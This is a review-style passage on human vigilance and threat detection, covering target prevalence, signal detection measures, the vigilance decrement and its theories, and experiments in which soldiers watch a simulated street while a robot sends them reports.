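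Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback either, yet their participants missed many more of the rare targets. A likely reason is that the researchers told participants the prevalence (how common targets were) before every set of 200 pictures. Beliefs about prevalence may therefore matter more than feedback itself.

A guard's feedback differs from both laboratory versions. A search of a harmless person soon exposes a false alarm, but the guard may never learn of a missed weapon. This one-sided feedback would presumably encourage a stricter criterion. None of these experiments tested it, but in an earlier one that Caruso and colleagues describe, researchers skewed feedback in the opposite direction by falsely telling participants that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses. The participants became more willing to report targets and caught more of the rare ones.

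### Reporting less or looking less

A higher c may mean that people see the target but want more evidence before reporting it, or that they stop searching before they reach it. Stopping early, like looking away, removes some hits and some false alarms, so the record can resemble that of a stricter watcher. Telling the two apart requires other evidence. The difference matters because an instruction to report doubtful cases can get a guard to report a weapon he noticed and dismissed, but not one he never looked at.

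Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that target prevalence affects two thresholds. One is the evidence a person needs before calling an item a target, and the other, the *quitting threshold*, determines how long the person searches before giving up. When the researchers varied prevalence, the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed, while sensitivity (d′) and the time taken to find a target did not.

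The time people usually take to find a target can also change their quitting threshold. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes an experiment in which the computer secretly inserted the target early or late in a search. People used to finding targets after about two seconds gave up on empty displays more than three seconds (about 25%) sooner than people in a control experiment. Eye tracking showed that they also inspected fewer items than people used to finding targets after four seconds. A guard who usually spots armed people at once might similarly stop examining a crowd too soon.

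Eye tracking can also show whether people missed a target because they never looked directly at it or because they looked at it and failed to report it. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which 10% of the pictures contained a target. People had never looked directly at the target in 76% of misses, and had looked at it in the rest. The experiment used still pictures, which people could dismiss whenever they liked.

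People sometimes notice a target but have already pressed "absent" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff let another ten people press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of targets at the three prevalences, much like the group in the table. After corrections, they missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. With 2% targets, participants had therefore noticed well over half of the tools they first appeared to miss. The calculated c rises whether a person is cautious, stops early or presses the wrong key, so it can't be used to tell these causes apart.

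Haste does not explain all misses. Fleck and Mitroff themselves cite an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which penalties for fast answers slowed people down, but misses stayed fairly high. There is also evidence that people sometimes answer from expectation when they are unsure. In *Prevalence based decisions undermine visual search* (2013), participants chose "present" more often when targets were common and the search was difficult. Their responses followed a similar pattern in an experiment with no targets.

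Becker and colleagues tested a task closer to a guard's, since a guard has no "absent" key to press or picture to dismiss. For 24 minutes, 24 letter-like shapes drifted across the screen, each taking six seconds, and participants pressed a key only when they saw a target. Other participants searched still displays that stayed up for six seconds whatever they pressed. Targets appeared in 10% or 40% of the six-second periods. Across both kinds of display, people caught 43.5% of the rarer targets and 48.4% of the more common ones. The researchers found no sign that this gap differed between moving and still displays, although a difference would be hard to detect when the gap itself is only about five points. When the displays moved and targets were rare, people caught 37% of the targets.

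In a second experiment, participants looked for Ts and Ls at the same time. Half of the periods contained a target, with one letter appearing in 40% of all periods and the other in 10%. Participants still missed the rarer letter more often, detecting it 37% of the time compared with 41% for the more common one. A general tendency to give up early cannot explain this difference, because it would affect both letters equally.

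Becker and colleagues therefore propose a different threshold. A quick first impression of the whole scene gives every item a level of activation, depending on how conspicuous it is and how much it resembles the target. The person examines only items above a threshold, which rises when targets are rare. On this view, people examine fewer items when targets are rare, rather than quitting sooner or simply demanding more evidence from each item they examine. The proposal fits the eye-tracking result from still pictures, but the researchers did not track eyes in the moving displays. Most of the moving targets people caught were near the upper middle of the screen, which suggests that participants waited there for items to come to them. A guard doing the same on a street would watch one doorway and not examine people passing at the edge of view.

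The false alarm results are inconclusive. A stricter criterion should reduce false alarms, but neither Becker and colleagues nor *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found an effect of prevalence on them. The latter suggests that people waiting for a target don't have to decide about each picture, so they have less reason to guess based on how common targets are. The false alarm rate in the moving displays was also only 1.6%, too low to show a small reduction clearly.

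### Target probability and event rate during a watch

An early vigilance experiment isolated target probability well. As Klein and Feltmate describe it, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds. In a target row, one disc was slightly larger than the others, and such rows made up between 2% and 36% of the total. Because the event rate stayed at 30 a minute, only the share of targets changed. Hits and false alarms both rose as targets became more common, which means that the criterion became more lenient. (Klein and Feltmate describe the shift in the opposite direction, but that cannot be reconciled with the hits and false alarms they report.)

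The 2025 image-timing experiment by Skinner and colleagues covered a narrower range, testing every participant at target probabilities of 10%, 15% and 20%. Participants responded more often when targets were more common, but this alone does not show a more lenient criterion, because even someone with a fixed criterion responds more often when there are more targets. The abstract reports no separate effect of probability on the criterion (c). It does report higher sensitivity (d′) at higher probabilities (p < 0.05), contrary to most visual search results. If the researchers entered probability as a proportion, their estimate implies that d′ rose by only about 0.09 between 10% and 20%. More frequent targets may have raised d′ by keeping people's attention on the screen, since even occasional lapses lower the calculated value.

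Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, varied target probability and event rate separately in a simulated cyber-defence watch. Twenty-four people monitored a list of internet addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes. At each update, two new entries appeared at the top and the older ones moved down. A target was a new entry that exactly matched one already in its column. The list updated 8 or 16 times a minute, and 5% or 20% of updates contained a target. Six people took part in each of the four conditions, with these average hit rates:

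| | 5% targets | 20% targets |
|---|---|---|
| **8 updates a minute** | 89% | 89% |
| **16 updates a minute** | 56% | 77% |

Doubling the event rate reduced hits from 89% to 66%, averaged over the two target probabilities. Raising the target probability from 5% to 20% increased hits from 72% to 83%, averaged over the two event rates. Almost all of this increase occurred at the faster rate, but the test for this interaction fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), and the averages are imprecise because each group had six people.

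The number of targets per minute is also a poor guide to performance. When 5% of events were targets, doubling the event rate doubled the targets from 0.4 to 0.8 a minute, but hits fell by a third. Participants had three seconds to respond in every condition, but the faster rate removed most of the pause between comparisons. They rated the workload at 60 out of 100 at the faster rate and 48 at the slower one. Target probability had no significant effect on workload.

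False alarms were below 1% overall, so Sawyer and colleagues did not analyse them or report d′ or c. Signal detection theory offers one possible explanation for the pattern. An ideal watcher who weighs misses and false alarms equally would catch 95% of targets at 20% probability and 90% at 5% with a d′ of 4, but 76% and 53% with a d′ of 2.5. If a faster event rate reduced sensitivity, a change in criterion could therefore lower hits noticeably at that rate but barely at the slower one. The explanation is incomplete, though, because a watcher with a d′ of 2.5 would also report 3.6% of distractors as targets when 20% of events were targets, which is hard to reconcile with an overall false alarm rate below 1%.

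Whether an event rate is fast depends on how much work each event requires. Sawyer and colleagues note that vigilance researchers usually call rates below 24 events a minute slow, but in pilot tests people could not do the cyber task effectively at 24 or more. Comparing disc sizes takes a glance, while the cyber task involves comparing a new twelve-digit address and its port number with several others, which takes seconds. A guard deciding whether a coat hides a weapon may be doing something closer to the cyber task. Event rate may also affect how quickly detection declines over a watch.

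Sawyer and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit both effects by flooding a network with harmless traffic that automatic filters flag as suspicious. This would lower the target probability for the people who check the flags and make a real attack more likely to get through. They call this a *prevalence denial attack*, but they did not test one. Adding artificial targets to raise the target probability also increases false alarms. An enemy at a cordon could try the same thing by sending unarmed people with suspicious-looking bags past the guard before anyone armed arrived. That would raise the event rate, lower the target probability and make the distractors more like targets.

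## How detection changes during a watch, and why

A guard's hit rate can fall during a watch even when the crowd, the share of armed people and their disguises stay the same. Researchers have studied this decline, called the vigilance decrement, for about 75 years. They agree that it is common but disagree about its causes.

### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how Norman Mackworth examined the conditions in which British radar operators worked, then reproduced their main features in a laboratory. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a plain white dial in small steps, about one a second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to press a key. These double steps were the targets, and they made up fewer than one in a hundred of the pointer's movements.

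Participants caught most of the double jumps at first, so they could evidently see them. Detection was about ten percentage points lower after the first half hour and then declined only slowly for the rest of the watch. Later experiments with lights, tones and simulated radar screens produced the same general pattern.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Klein and Feltmate report that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call gives the watcher little rest, so its effect is hard to explain if tiredness alone causes the decline.

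People also respond more slowly as a watch goes on. An early review concluded that slower responses and missed targets reflected the same psychological change, but recent work separates them. In a computer test called the ANTI-Vea, participants must decide whether an arrow is slightly out of line. They must also stop a counter as fast as possible whenever one appears, which requires only a quick reaction. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, studies of caffeine and exercise suggest that these two abilities are partly separate. A guard who answers the radio promptly may therefore still be missing armed people.

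### How much detection falls, and how quickly

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies from the first two decades of research. He found a pattern only after grouping the studies by how well people detected targets at the start. Without that grouping, the results plotted against time on watch showed little more than random scatter. On average, detection fell by about ten percentage points, with half the loss occurring within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within about 35.

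These figures are rough. Few of the studies had measured detection before the watch, so Teichner used the highest rate from the first 30 minutes as the starting level. This choice would show some decline even if detection had not changed, because a score that is high by chance is usually followed by lower ones. He also drew the average curves by eye, and individual studies varied widely around them.

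Detection tended to fall more when the eyes had to keep moving or adapting, for example to follow a pointer or watch a flashing light. Teichner attributed the extra decline to visual fatigue. Detection fell most when people watched for occasional pauses in a smoothly sweeping clock hand. In one experiment with this clock, it fell steeply when the pauses were shortest but only modestly when they lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds. How long a target stays visible can therefore affect how much detection declines.

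The ten-point average is a poor forecast for a guard on a roof. Teichner left out studies in which people had to search freely for a target's location, which is much of what a guard does. He also noted that detection tends to decline less in complex scenes, with several kinds of target or irrelevant objects, than in simple ones. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that a steep drop followed by a plateau fits group data well but rarely fits individuals, so a commander cannot use the average curve to predict when a particular guard will start missing people.

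### Stricter criterion, lower sensitivity or looking away

Signal detection theory allowed researchers to ask whether watchers lose sensitivity (d′) or adopt a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate recount that two pairs of researchers reached opposite conclusions in 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter while d′ stayed the same. However, hits did not fall in their experiment, so there was no decrement to explain. Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor used the sweeping clock hand and found that d′ fell, even when participants had to choose between alternatives, which removes the influence of the criterion.

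Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965, in which a light flashed every 3.5 seconds and the target was a slightly brighter flash. Participants classified every flash and said whether they were sure, and d′ again did not decline. In Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment with rows of discs, hits and false alarms both tended to fall over time, but d′ did not.

By 1970, Swets and Kristofferson could list more than ten studies that found no loss of sensitivity (d′) during a watch. Much of the evidence for a loss came from Mackworth and Taylor's clock. Swets then reviewed about 30 newer studies, roughly half of them from industry. Observers' criterion for reporting a target consistently became stricter over time. This shift almost always explained some of the missed targets and often explained all of them. When d′ did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%.

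Jerison and Pickett suggested that watchers repeatedly decide whether to pay attention to the display they are monitoring. When a guard daydreams or glances at the robot's display, the lapse in attention can be mistaken for a stricter criterion for reporting targets and lower sensitivity to them. The recent studies that measured lapses separately found that they contribute to the decline in detection during a watch.

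### Comparing side by side and comparing from memory

Jane Mackworth found that in a task with occasional brighter flashes, sensitivity (d′) declined when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies then sorted existing experiments by event rate and by the kind of comparison the watcher had to make.

In a *simultaneous* task, everything needed to recognise a target is present at once. A person looking for a dim light next to a brighter one can compare the two. In a *successive* task, the person must compare each event with a standard held in memory. If both lights dim together, for example, the person has to remember how bright they usually are to notice the change. Parasuraman and Davies found that sensitivity declined only in successive tasks with a high event rate.

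Parasuraman compared simultaneous and successive tasks using sounds. In the simultaneous task, participants heard bursts of noise and listened for a tone within them. In the successive task, they heard a series of tones and listened for one that was slightly louder. Sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes, and about one in 15 was a target. Parasuraman estimated d′ from participants' confidence ratings. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but d′ fell only in the successive task at the faster rate, when people had to judge loudness from memory.

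With these sounds, only the simultaneous task involved detecting something in noise, which could also have explained the results. Parasuraman therefore ran a second experiment with pairs of lights. Participants looked for one dimmer light, a small circle in one of the lights, or a slight dimming of both. Hits fell in all three tasks, but d′ fell only in the task where both lights dimmed and participants had to rely on memory.

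The usual explanation is that comparing from memory takes mental capacity at every event. The watcher has to retrieve the standard, compare it with the new event and keep it ready for the next one. A fast sequence leaves little time for this. The psychologist Michael Posner suggested instead that frequent repetition dulls the brain's response to similar events. But dulling alone should also impair side-by-side comparisons when events come equally fast, which did not happen in Parasuraman's experiments.

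Swets placed the boundary between slow and fast event rates at one event every 2.5 seconds, or 24 a minute. Above that rate, sensitivity (d′) can decline in a successive task, where the observer compares each event with a remembered standard, but it does not always do so. Norman Mackworth's original clock is a likely exception. Its pointer moved 60 times a minute, and participants presumably had to remember the size of a normal step. When Jane Mackworth compared it with a clock that had a sweeping hand, d′ declined only with the sweeping hand.

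In 1995, Judi See and colleagues challenged the claim that sensitivity losses occur only in fast successive tasks. Their meta-analysis covered 138 experimental conditions and also distinguished sensory tasks, such as judging brightness, from cognitive tasks, which use letters or digits. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity from the start to the end of the watch by a measure of its variability. Larger numbers in the table mean greater losses. The published breakdown covers 136 of the 138 conditions.

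| Comparison | Event rate | Material | Conditions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Low | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| Side by side | Low | Cognitive | 1 | 0.00 |
| Side by side | High | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Side by side | High | Cognitive | 30 | 0.47 |
| From memory | Low | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| From memory | Low | Cognitive | 3 | 0.78 |
| From memory | High | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
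| From memory | High | Cognitive | 5 | 0.76 |

Part of the original taxonomy's pattern remains. When people compared sensory events from memory, the average loss was nearly twice as large at high event rates as at low ones. But the largest average loss came from sensory tasks with low event rates and side-by-side comparisons, where the taxonomy predicts no loss. That average is based on only seven conditions, and near-zero false-alarm rates may have inflated losses throughout the table. Klein and Feltmate recommend repeating the classification with methods that avoid this distortion.

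### Where a perimeter watch fits

Parasuraman and Davies classified simple laboratory displays, so placing a perimeter watch in their scheme takes some judgement. Spotting an openly carried rifle is closest to a simultaneous task, because the guard must know what a rifle looks like but need not compare one passer-by with the previous one. The guard must remember the earlier scene to notice that a parked van has moved, that a door is now ajar or that the same man has walked past three times, so these are successive tasks.

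Looking for concealed weapons is harder to classify. On a busy street, the task is simultaneous because a guard can compare a man's stiff walk with the way people around him are moving. If the street is empty, the guard has to compare his walk with a memory of how people normally walk, which makes the task successive. A perimeter watch therefore involves both kinds of task, but looking for visible weapons is mainly simultaneous.

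The task is also slow, since the guard on the roof judges about two people a minute, far below the boundary of 24. The taxonomy therefore predicts that the guard will mostly become stricter over time but will still be able to tell armed people from unarmed ones. The seven slow conditions in the 1995 meta-analysis are a reason not to rely too heavily on that prediction. Two of the three event rates that Barber and colleagues used were above the boundary. If any of the soldiers' judgements depended on memory, those two rates could have reduced sensitivity in a way that a quiet street would not.

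### Competing explanations

Watchers may become stricter about what they report because they learn how rare targets are. Teichner notes that experimenters usually give participants a short practice session in which targets are much more frequent than in the watch itself. People may therefore start the watch expecting too many targets and reporting too readily, then adjust. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this idea. Participants at first made more reports than there were targets, and their reports then fell towards the true number. If this explanation is right, practice at the true rate should remove much of the decline in detection. The explanation does not cover lapses or a real loss of sensitivity, and an experienced guard should already know that armed people are rare.

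*Resource-depletion* theory holds that telling targets from distractors uses a limited mental resource faster than the person can replace it, so harder tasks should produce steeper declines in detection. Several experiments have found this, and sleep deprivation, which presumably leaves people with less of the resource at the start, makes the decline worse. The main difficulty is that nobody has clearly identified the resource. Glucose is one candidate, but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites research in which low blood sugar did not impair sustained attention. A recent proposal is that the brain draws on energy stored as glycogen in cells called astrocytes when continuing the task seems worthwhile. This could explain why rewards improve performance only briefly, but researchers have not yet shown that glycogen causes these changes.

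*Underload* theories predict nearly the opposite. According to these theories, a dull task bores people until they perform it mindlessly or start thinking about something else. Making the task more varied or engaging should therefore help, and in several experiments it did. People have also performed worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks at once, and they report more unrelated thoughts as a watch goes on. But these theories don't easily explain why performance often declines more steeply when targets are harder to tell from non-targets. The reports of unrelated thoughts also don't establish that mind-wandering causes the decline, since people may start daydreaming because they have already stopped trying.

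Some researchers combine the two views and suggest that people watch best at a moderate level of demand. One experiment found marked declines under low and high mental load but none under intermediate load. A later study did not reproduce the effect. Unless researchers define "moderate" in advance, the idea is also hard to refute, because they can call any task that produces a decline too easy or too hard.

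According to the *resource-control* account, the mind wanders by default, and a person gradually loses the control needed to keep attention on the task, even though mental resources do not run out. The ability to resist distractions should therefore decline along with detection. One study found a small correlation between these declines, but another found no decline in control over time. The theory also has trouble explaining why control weakens. Its proponents suggest that people adopt less effortful strategies as they adjust to the rarity of targets, but this does not explain how or when they make that change.

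*Opportunity-cost* models propose that detection declines because people unconsciously weigh the value of continuing to watch against the value of doing something else. On a quiet street, watching seems less valuable over time, and other uses of attention become more tempting. Rewards should therefore help, as they do for a short time, and attractive alternatives nearby should make the decline worse. These values are hard to measure separately from behaviour. If the only evidence that the opportunity cost rose is that someone stopped watching, the model explains very little.

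Klein and Feltmate expect no single theory to account for every decline, and the evidence supports them, but the cause still matters for a guard with a robot teammate. If detection declines because mental resources run out, reading the robot's messages should make the decline worse. If boredom is the cause, occasional messages could help. On the opportunity-cost view, an interesting robot display might keep the guard alert but draw attention away from the street.

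### Four hours with little to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) examined what people do when a largely automatic system needs them only occasionally. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes the experiment in detail. Thirty people each spent four hours supervising four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Software planned the vehicles' work and prompted the person to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The person also identified targets, approved weapon launches and answered messages from command.

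Three participants at a time worked on separate missions in the same room, with snacks, magazines, phones and internet access. The researchers classified their attention from video recordings. On average, participants gave the display their full attention for 34% of the time, divided their attention between it and something else for 22%, and paid it no attention for 44%. Individual participants were distracted for between 7% and 79% of the time. Full attention decreased over the first three hours and then levelled off.

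Participants spent about 11% of the session using the system, although the required work took less than 2%. They created extra searches and asked for new plans, and the total was similar whether the software prompted them every 10 minutes or every 30. Hart concluded that people are uncomfortable with so little to do. The extra activity was associated with better performance in finding and destroying targets but worse automatic tracking, possibly because it interrupted the software. This fits the underload view and also shows that bored supervisors may look for work in ways that interfere with the machine.

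Distraction did not reliably lead to poor performance. People who spent more time fully focused on the display tended to find and destroy targets more effectively, but the correlation was modest (0.37, p = 0.056). Mastracchio and colleagues report that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best performer scored only 1% below the best by switching attention back to the display at intervals. Mastracchio and colleagues report that this person was distracted for almost a third of the session, but *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, puts the figure at about 45%, compared with 10% for the best performer.

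The study measured changes in attention more directly than changes in detection. Each participant had at most four targets to find and two hostile ones to destroy, too few to calculate an hourly hit rate. Participants generally reacted faster to the system's prompts as the four hours went on. The recordings could not show whether someone facing the display was thinking about something else.

Periodic checking worked partly because the simulated targets remained available until someone found them, so a late check delayed detection but did not necessarily cause a miss. On a real watch, a person might leave before the guard checks again. Suppose a guard alternates between watching the street and looking elsewhere, for 30 seconds each. A person who is in view for ten seconds has a one-in-three chance of passing unseen, while someone who stays for more than 30 seconds will be there when the guard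 looks back.

How distracted people get also depends heavily on who is watching. Mkrtchyan and colleagues ran a similar simulation with nine students, who each completed two four-hour sessions. The students were distracted only 12% of the time and gave the display their full attention 64% of the time. They scored low on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom, which the researchers thought might explain the low distraction. Within the group, however, these scores did not predict performance, and the best and worst performers had the same score. Full attention dropped in the second session, and several participants said they felt less need to monitor the system once they knew it.

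### Is the decline a product of dull experiments?

Peter Hancock, a psychologist who studies human performance, argues that experiments largely create the decrement they measure. He points to boring displays and to watches that other people impose on participants. According to *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (Wohleber and colleagues, 2019), Joel Warm and colleagues held instead that automation encourages a decline however good the display is, because it turns active operators into monitors.

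Their own experiment used a more realistic task than watching a clock. For two hours, 131 participants supervised several simulated drones and carried out two surveillance tasks with help from automation. Accuracy fell over time on the more demanding task, especially when the automation was less reliable. This shows that accuracy can also decline in tasks other than clock-watching. But the experiment was a simulation with deliberately low mental demands, so it cannot show how experienced operators perform when the consequences are real.

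Mammography provides some of the best evidence for Hancock's view. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes a study in which mammogram readers did not become less sensitive to signs of cancer over time, and suggests that the high stakes may have helped. If "sensitivity" has its usual medical meaning, the share of cancers found, their hit rate did not fall. But if it means d′, they could still have become stricter about what they reported as cancer. Mammogram readers should also have an advantage over guards, because an image stays on the screen while a passer-by walks out of view. They can often set their own pace too, which improves performance in vigilance tasks.

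The review also cites evidence against Hancock. In realistic studies of automated driving, people became worse at detecting critical events over time, and studies of surveillance and military monitoring found similar declines. The industrial studies that Swets reviewed extended the evidence for a stricter criterion beyond the laboratory. Rats and jumping spiders also respond less as a task continues, which suggests that the decline does not depend entirely on people resenting a researcher's instructions. But the animal experiments were artificial too, and dolphins in another study kept detecting target tones for at least 120 hours.

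Accounts from working operators often describe boredom without measuring detection. Mkrtchyan and colleagues quote a Predator drone pilot who described "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake until someone walks out". They also cite an airliner that flew 150 miles past its destination in 2009, and research on air traffic controllers in which planning mistakes made up a larger share of errors when traffic was light. These examples show that inattention is a real operational problem, but nobody counted the targets operators caught and missed from hour to hour, so we can't tell whether detection fell during a shift.

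Hancock's criticism is therefore strongest as a warning against applying laboratory figures to every job. It is less reassuring about perimeter guards, because someone else usually decides when the watch begins and ends, the guard cannot control when people appear, and in most hours no armed person appears. If the decrement occurs because watches are imposed and monotonous, it may also occur in ordinary guard duty.

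## Threat detection while a robot sends reports

Barber and colleagues come closest to measuring how well people with training keep spotting threats while a robot reports to them. Their 29 participants came from the Officer Candidate School at Fort Benning, Georgia, and their average age was about 27. Few knew much about robots. They first had half an hour of narrated training, including about a minute of detection practice. Up to 15 at a time then worked in the same room, each alone at a computer with headphones on.

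### Two neighbourhoods to judge

The screen showed a Middle Eastern town through the eyes of a soldier on foot. The viewpoint moved automatically round a square circuit. Each side, which Barber and colleagues call a route, took about two and a half minutes. Of the people who appeared, 13.33% were targets, half of them enemy soldiers and half armed civilians. The participant clicked on each target and heard a camera shutter, but never learned whether the click was right. The researchers had explained that the clicks took photographs, which would help the robot learn to recognise threats.

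The robot was out of sight on its own circuit, and participants could request a report from it with two buttons in the top left corner of the screen. One button showed a text report with the number of threats and harmless people near the robot, and the other showed a picture from its camera with boxes around the threats. A new report became available every ten seconds. The view of the participants' own street kept moving while they read.

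Participants also had to decide which routes were safe. Their own route was unsafe if they had seen three or more people with rocket launchers. The robot's route was unsafe if three reports in a row were unsafe, and a report was unsafe if it contained three threats or a single rocket launcher. A printed sheet listed these rules. The simulation stopped at two random moments on each route, and again at the end, so that participants could answer questions about both neighbourhoods.

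### Hits at three event rates

Each participant completed two circuits with the reporting robot. In one, people appeared at a constant rate of 30 a minute. In the other, the rate was 15 a minute for one half and 60 for the other, and the order of the two rates varied between participants. To compare equal amounts of time, the researchers scored only the first half of the constant-rate circuit. The target counts in the table are estimates based on the event rate, the target probability and a duration of five minutes per condition.

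| | 15 events a minute | 30 events a minute | 60 events a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Targets shown (estimate)** | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| **Targets detected** | 91.4% | 96.6% | 87.9% |
| **Standard deviation between soldiers (points)** | 15.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| **Targets missed per soldier (estimate)** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| **Reports requested per route** | 11.7 | 12.9 | 9.2 |

The drop in detection was statistically reliable only from the moderate to the high rate (p = 0.004). The percentage drop was modest, but the high rate also doubled the number of targets, so the average soldier missed about seven times as many armed people in the same five minutes. Soldiers requested fewer reports at the high rate than at the other two. Their workload ratings did not differ reliably between rates and averaged below 30 out of 100 at all three.

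The other two comparisons are inconclusive. The 95% confidence intervals implied by the published test results run from about −1 to 12 percentage points for the moderate rate's advantage over the low rate, and from about −0.5 to 7 for the low rate's advantage over the high rate. The low rate had only ten targets, so each miss lowered a soldier's score by ten percentage points.

Detection rates also varied widely between soldiers. If everyone at the high rate had had the same 88% chance of catching each of 40 targets, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about five percentage points, but the actual figure was three times that. Since nobody can score above 100%, a few soldiers must have missed far more targets than average, which matters to a commander relying on a single guard.

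### Is the moderate rate really the best?

The higher scores at the moderate rate in the table may not mean that people watch best at a moderate level of demand, because the conditions differed in other ways. The low and high rates both came from the circuit on which the pace changed abruptly halfway round, while the moderate rate came from the circuit on which it stayed the same. Scores for the moderate rate also always came from the first five minutes of a circuit, but some soldiers met the low rate, and others the high rate, in the second five. Tiredness, or surprise at the change of pace, could have lowered the scores at both extremes. Only the low and high rates can be compared within a single circuit, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.083).

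Barber and colleagues had expected detection to be best at the low event rate and worst at the high one, but concluded that the task was probably too easy for the rate to make much difference. The soldiers could recognise targets by their uniforms or visible weapons, so the task was closer to spotting an openly carried rifle than a concealed one.

False alarms were too rare to calculate d′, so the lower hit rate at 60 events a minute could reflect poorer discrimination, a stricter criterion or moments when the soldier was reading about the robot's street. The soldier could also have recognised everyone in a crowded scene but had too little time to click on them all.

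The experiment also cannot show whether detection declines over a watch. Each condition lasted only five minutes, and the stops for questions divided that time into stretches averaging less than a minute. A telephone call could interrupt the decline on Mackworth's clock, so such frequent questions might well prevent it. The questions about rocket launchers also repeatedly reminded soldiers what to look for.

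On the simulated patrol, new people came into view because the soldier advanced, and the scenery changed too. A guard at a fixed post, such as a roof, looks at the same doors and corners for hours and has to notice changes in a familiar scene. The patrol is probably less monotonous, but the soldier has no chance to learn what is normal for the street.

### What did the reports cost?

The soldiers never watched the street without a robot, so the experiment cannot show how many targets they missed because they were reading reports. They caught 96.6% of the targets while requesting reports at a moderate event rate. At the high event rate, they might have caught more targets without the reports.

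Comparisons between soldiers are also inconclusive. The number of reports a soldier requested was almost uncorrelated with detection (r = 0.07), but with 29 people the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.4. Harder-working soldiers may also have put more effort into every task, including requesting reports, which would confound the comparison. Soldiers who requested more reports were considerably better at judging whether their own route was safe (r = 0.56). The researchers had expected the opposite and suggest that motivation explains the result.

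The screen layout probably limited how much the reports interfered with threat detection. Reports appeared in a corner of the monitor that showed the street, so reading one took only a small eye movement. A soldier on patrol would have to look down at a chest-mounted or handheld device, then look up and find the street again. The time that a target stays in view also matters. If a guard spends two seconds out of every twelve reading a report, he still has at least eight seconds to see an armed man who takes ten seconds to cross the street. But he can completely miss a man who is visible only for the second and a half it takes to step from a doorway into an alley.

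Soldiers asked for a report about once every 12 seconds on average, close to the fastest rate at which the robot could supply new ones. They could label the robot's route unsafe only after three bad reports in a row, so anyone who skipped reports risked missing such a run. Barber and colleagues treat the rate of requests as a sign of how often soldiers want to hear from a robot, but this rule is a simpler explanation. Without it, soldiers might have been content with far fewer reports.

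The drop at the high rate is more informative, because the rules were the same at every rate. When the street was busier, soldiers requested about 29% fewer reports than at the moderate rate. They evidently gave up some of the robot's information to watch their own surroundings, but their detection still fell. The researchers infer that a robot should not report on a fixed schedule regardless of how busy its partner is.

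Seventeen soldiers mostly chose text and twelve mostly chose pictures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several who liked text said it was quicker because it gave the totals, whereas with a picture they had to count. All but four used both formats at some point.

### When the robot asked for help

On a third circuit, the robot sent the soldier 32 requests in about ten minutes. Each included an aerial view, a picture from the robot's camera and a question about which way to go or which building to watch. People appeared at 30 a minute, as on the constant-rate circuit. The street scene paused until the soldier answered, which took between 3.8 and 5.1 seconds on average, depending on the design of the request.

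Because the scene paused, soldiers could not miss a target while they were answering. Barber and colleagues paused it to judge the designs on their own merits, and they acknowledge that they therefore did not measure how much answering interferes with detection. Even so, soldiers caught only 88.5% to 91.2% of targets on this circuit, compared with 96.6% at the same event rate when they could request reports at will. The researchers did not test this difference, and the two figures come from different parts of the experiment. If the difference is real, the interruptions impaired detection even though the scene was paused. A soldier who returns to a street after studying a map has to work out again who is where and whom they have already checked.

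Soldiers answered the requests poorly, choosing correctly in 45% to 72% of cases. The description suggests that each request offered two options, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Soldiers chose the correct route 72% of the time with long arrows that showed where each route led and what stood in the way, and 55% of the time with short arrows. They also found the long arrows more demanding. For buildings, one design drew boxes round the candidates, and the other also greyed out their surroundings. Soldiers rated the greyed-out version as more usable but answered correctly 45% of the time with it, compared with 57% with boxes alone.

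These results mean that a robot can stop, ask a person a clear question and still get a wrong answer, and that the display people prefer may not be the one that helps them most. But the soldiers had other work to do, had no stake in how the robot fared and never learned which answers were right. This may have encouraged them to answer quickly and return to watching the street.

### Students caught more when the street was busier

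The three event rates came from an experiment to find tasks that reliably produce low, medium and high workload, described in *Establishing Workload Manipulations Utilizing a Simulated Environment* (Abich, Reinerman-Jones and Taylor, 2013). University students watched the video feed of a robot as it drove itself through the same kind of simulated town. They reported a target by clicking a "threat detect" button and then the person on the screen. They worked for five blocks of six minutes, with no reports from the robot to read. Because of a logging error, detection scores were available for only 29 of the 56 students.

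| Events a minute | Target probability | Targets a minute | Targets detected | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13.3% | 2 | 58.3% | 27.1 |
| 30 | 6.7% | 2 | 68.1% | 28.2 |
| 30 | 13.3% | 4 | 68.3% | 30.3 |
| 30 | 26.7% | 8 | 78.7% | 32.3 |
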